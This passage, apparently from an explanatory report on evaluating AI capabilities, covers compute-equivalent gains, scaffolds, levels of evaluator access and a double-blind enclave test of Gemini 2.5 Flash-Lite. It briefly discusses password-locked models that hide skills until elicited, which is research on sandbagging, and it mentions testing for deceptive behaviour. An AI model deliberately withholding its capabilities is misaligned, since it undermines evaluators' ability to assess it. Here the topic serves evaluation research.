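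Whether the distinction matters depends on what access users have to the model. If customers can only send prompts, they can't teach it a skill that takes a thousand examples to learn. If the developer releases the parameters or sells fine-tuning, users can teach the skill, and an evaluator who wants to know what they could do should count it.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge test are not equally hard to get. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an enhancement as a plain model trained with compute C′, then

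compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One of their conversions concerns Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate training compute at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. The ratio is about 20, and the gain is larger than that because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3. Learning to use the tools took about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the original training.

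Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. With the illustrative slope from the earlier worked example, a twentyfold increase in compute would raise the log-odds by 1.3, which takes a score from 54% to 81%. A reader who correctly estimated the plain model's score would then underestimate the same model with good tools by 27 points.

The unit is limited because it measures the gain on a single test. Toolformer's gain was only about 7 on question answering, and it had none in translation. More training compute usually helps with many tasks at once, so a gain of 20 on one test is a much smaller improvement overall than training with twenty times the compute.

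Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so their figures also depend on which models were available for comparison. They estimate that asking Google's PaLM to reason step by step improved its mathematics as much as using about 9 times more training compute would have. They base this on the 62-billion-parameter version, which gained more from reasoning than it would have from growing to 540 billion parameters, the next size up. PaLM had no size in between or above, so the data could not give a more exact figure. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in more than tools and size, so part of Toolformer's estimated gain may come from other differences in training. C′ has no sensible value if a plain model can't do a task at all, as with running chemistry experiments through a robot.

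### What a given actor could get out of a model

The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed are cheap enough for many people to try, so no developer can test every combination before release. Goemans and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate what a given actor could get a model to do, rather than the model's maximum capability. That estimate may be very different for a student with a subscription than for a government, even if both use the same model.

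They divide non-model gain into three kinds. Inference gain comes from extra computation. Their example is a method of repeatedly combining answers, which brought a Qwen model with only four billion parameters level with OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Systems gain comes from scaffolds and tools, such as the complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025 for an espionage campaign. Asset gain comes from restricted assets, which could include a secret list of software flaws.

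Inference gain follows trends, so an evaluator can partly forecast it. Systems gain is harder to forecast because a new scaffold can appear at any time, and anyone can copy it once it is published. Asset gain is the hardest to forecast because the people who could measure it usually can't share the asset.

Goemans and colleagues argue that asset gain could be large, citing a finding by Davidson and colleagues that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is weak evidence. One of Davidson's figures above 1,000 is for carefully cleaned science texts combined with a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the cleaned texts alone gave a gain of more than 67 in mathematics. The texts were also not secret, so the figure does not show what classified data would add.

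Some critics object that the base model still limits what scaffolding can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and a clever scaffold around a weak model might have achieved little. Goemans and colleagues answer that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still require the best model.

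The measurements from earlier sections support parts of both positions. Ruiloba Portilla's data support the critics, because extra tokens only partly made up for less training compute. But in AISI's tests, newer models gained more from each increase in budget. Better models and better elicitation seem to multiply each other's effects, so an evaluation that was thorough enough for last year's model may miss more of what this year's model can do. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures that start below the level of capability considered dangerous.

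### What each level of access allows

An outsider with only the ordinary interface can take the first four steps of elicitation if the service returns enough detail to find faults and permits large budgets. The result is a lower bound on capability, and the outsider can't tell from the interface alone how far it is below the true level.

A fine-tuning service adds the fifth step. Fine-tuning can reveal skills that no known prompt brings out, but the provider decides which training to allow and may change the underlying model. The outsider also can't look inside the model to see why a score rose.

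An evaluator who has the parameters can do everything described so far, including grafting. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of test for which evaluators ask for this access, including reading and steering a model's internal state and repeating a run exactly. But the parameters do not include the developer's inference procedure. Someone who obtained GPT-6 Astra's parameters could run them with any search or voting scheme, but would not learn from them how Astra Pro works.

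According to Le and colleagues, some researchers treat scores from altered models as upper estimates of capability because the alterations can reach skills that prompts miss. The Mistral results show that these scores aren't a strict limit, so even full access to a model only improves the lower bound on its capability. The password-locked base model scored 57.8% with five examples in its prompt, but 52.3% with the best method that changed the model itself.

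MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes also giving outside evaluators access to intermediate versions of a model and its training data. An evaluator could then check whether a skill had appeared earlier in training and later stopped showing, which would help to distinguish drawing out an existing skill from teaching a new one.

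### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Developers rarely give outsiders the parameters of a leading closed model, and evaluators may not want to send secret test questions through an interface the developer can read. In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a way to keep the parameters secret from the evaluator and the questions secret from the developer. They had tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model.

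The test runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. It has four main stages:

1. One party starts the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in it. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends in the model and its inference code, and the evaluator sends in the questions and grading code.
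3. Each side may hide parts of its code from the other. The hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the model answers the questions, the evaluator receives the agreed results, and the enclave shuts down.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote PySyft, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's parameters and that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

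The method keeps questions and parameters private, but by itself it does not test capability, and it adds no better prompts, larger budgets or fine-tuning. Both sets of questions concerned safety, so they measured whether the model would produce harmful content, not the best work it could do. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and according to MINT Research nobody published a safety score for the model.

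Keeping a test private makes its score more trustworthy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives preventing contamination as the main purpose of this privacy. An uncontaminated score is a more reliable lower bound on the model's capability, but it is no closer to the true capability.

Google did not have time to rewrite all of its inference code with approved functions, as the pilot's design required, so some of the code remained closed to inspection. AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that owns the computers. In this pilot, that company was Google, which also developed the model under test, and Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprint. The guarantee that Google could not see the questions therefore rests partly on trust in Google.

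The enclave hides the inference code by design, so it reveals little more about a secret inference procedure than the ordinary interface does. The fingerprint identifies the software in the enclave, but it doesn't prove that Google uses the same model and procedure to serve its customers.

The design could support deeper tests than the pilot ran. The parameters are inside the enclave, so a program that both sides had approved could in principle fine-tune the model or examine its internal state and report only the results. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, and MINT Research reports that legal agreements and code review cost more. Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU, but the largest models need many, and the partners have not yet shown that the method works on an encrypted cluster.
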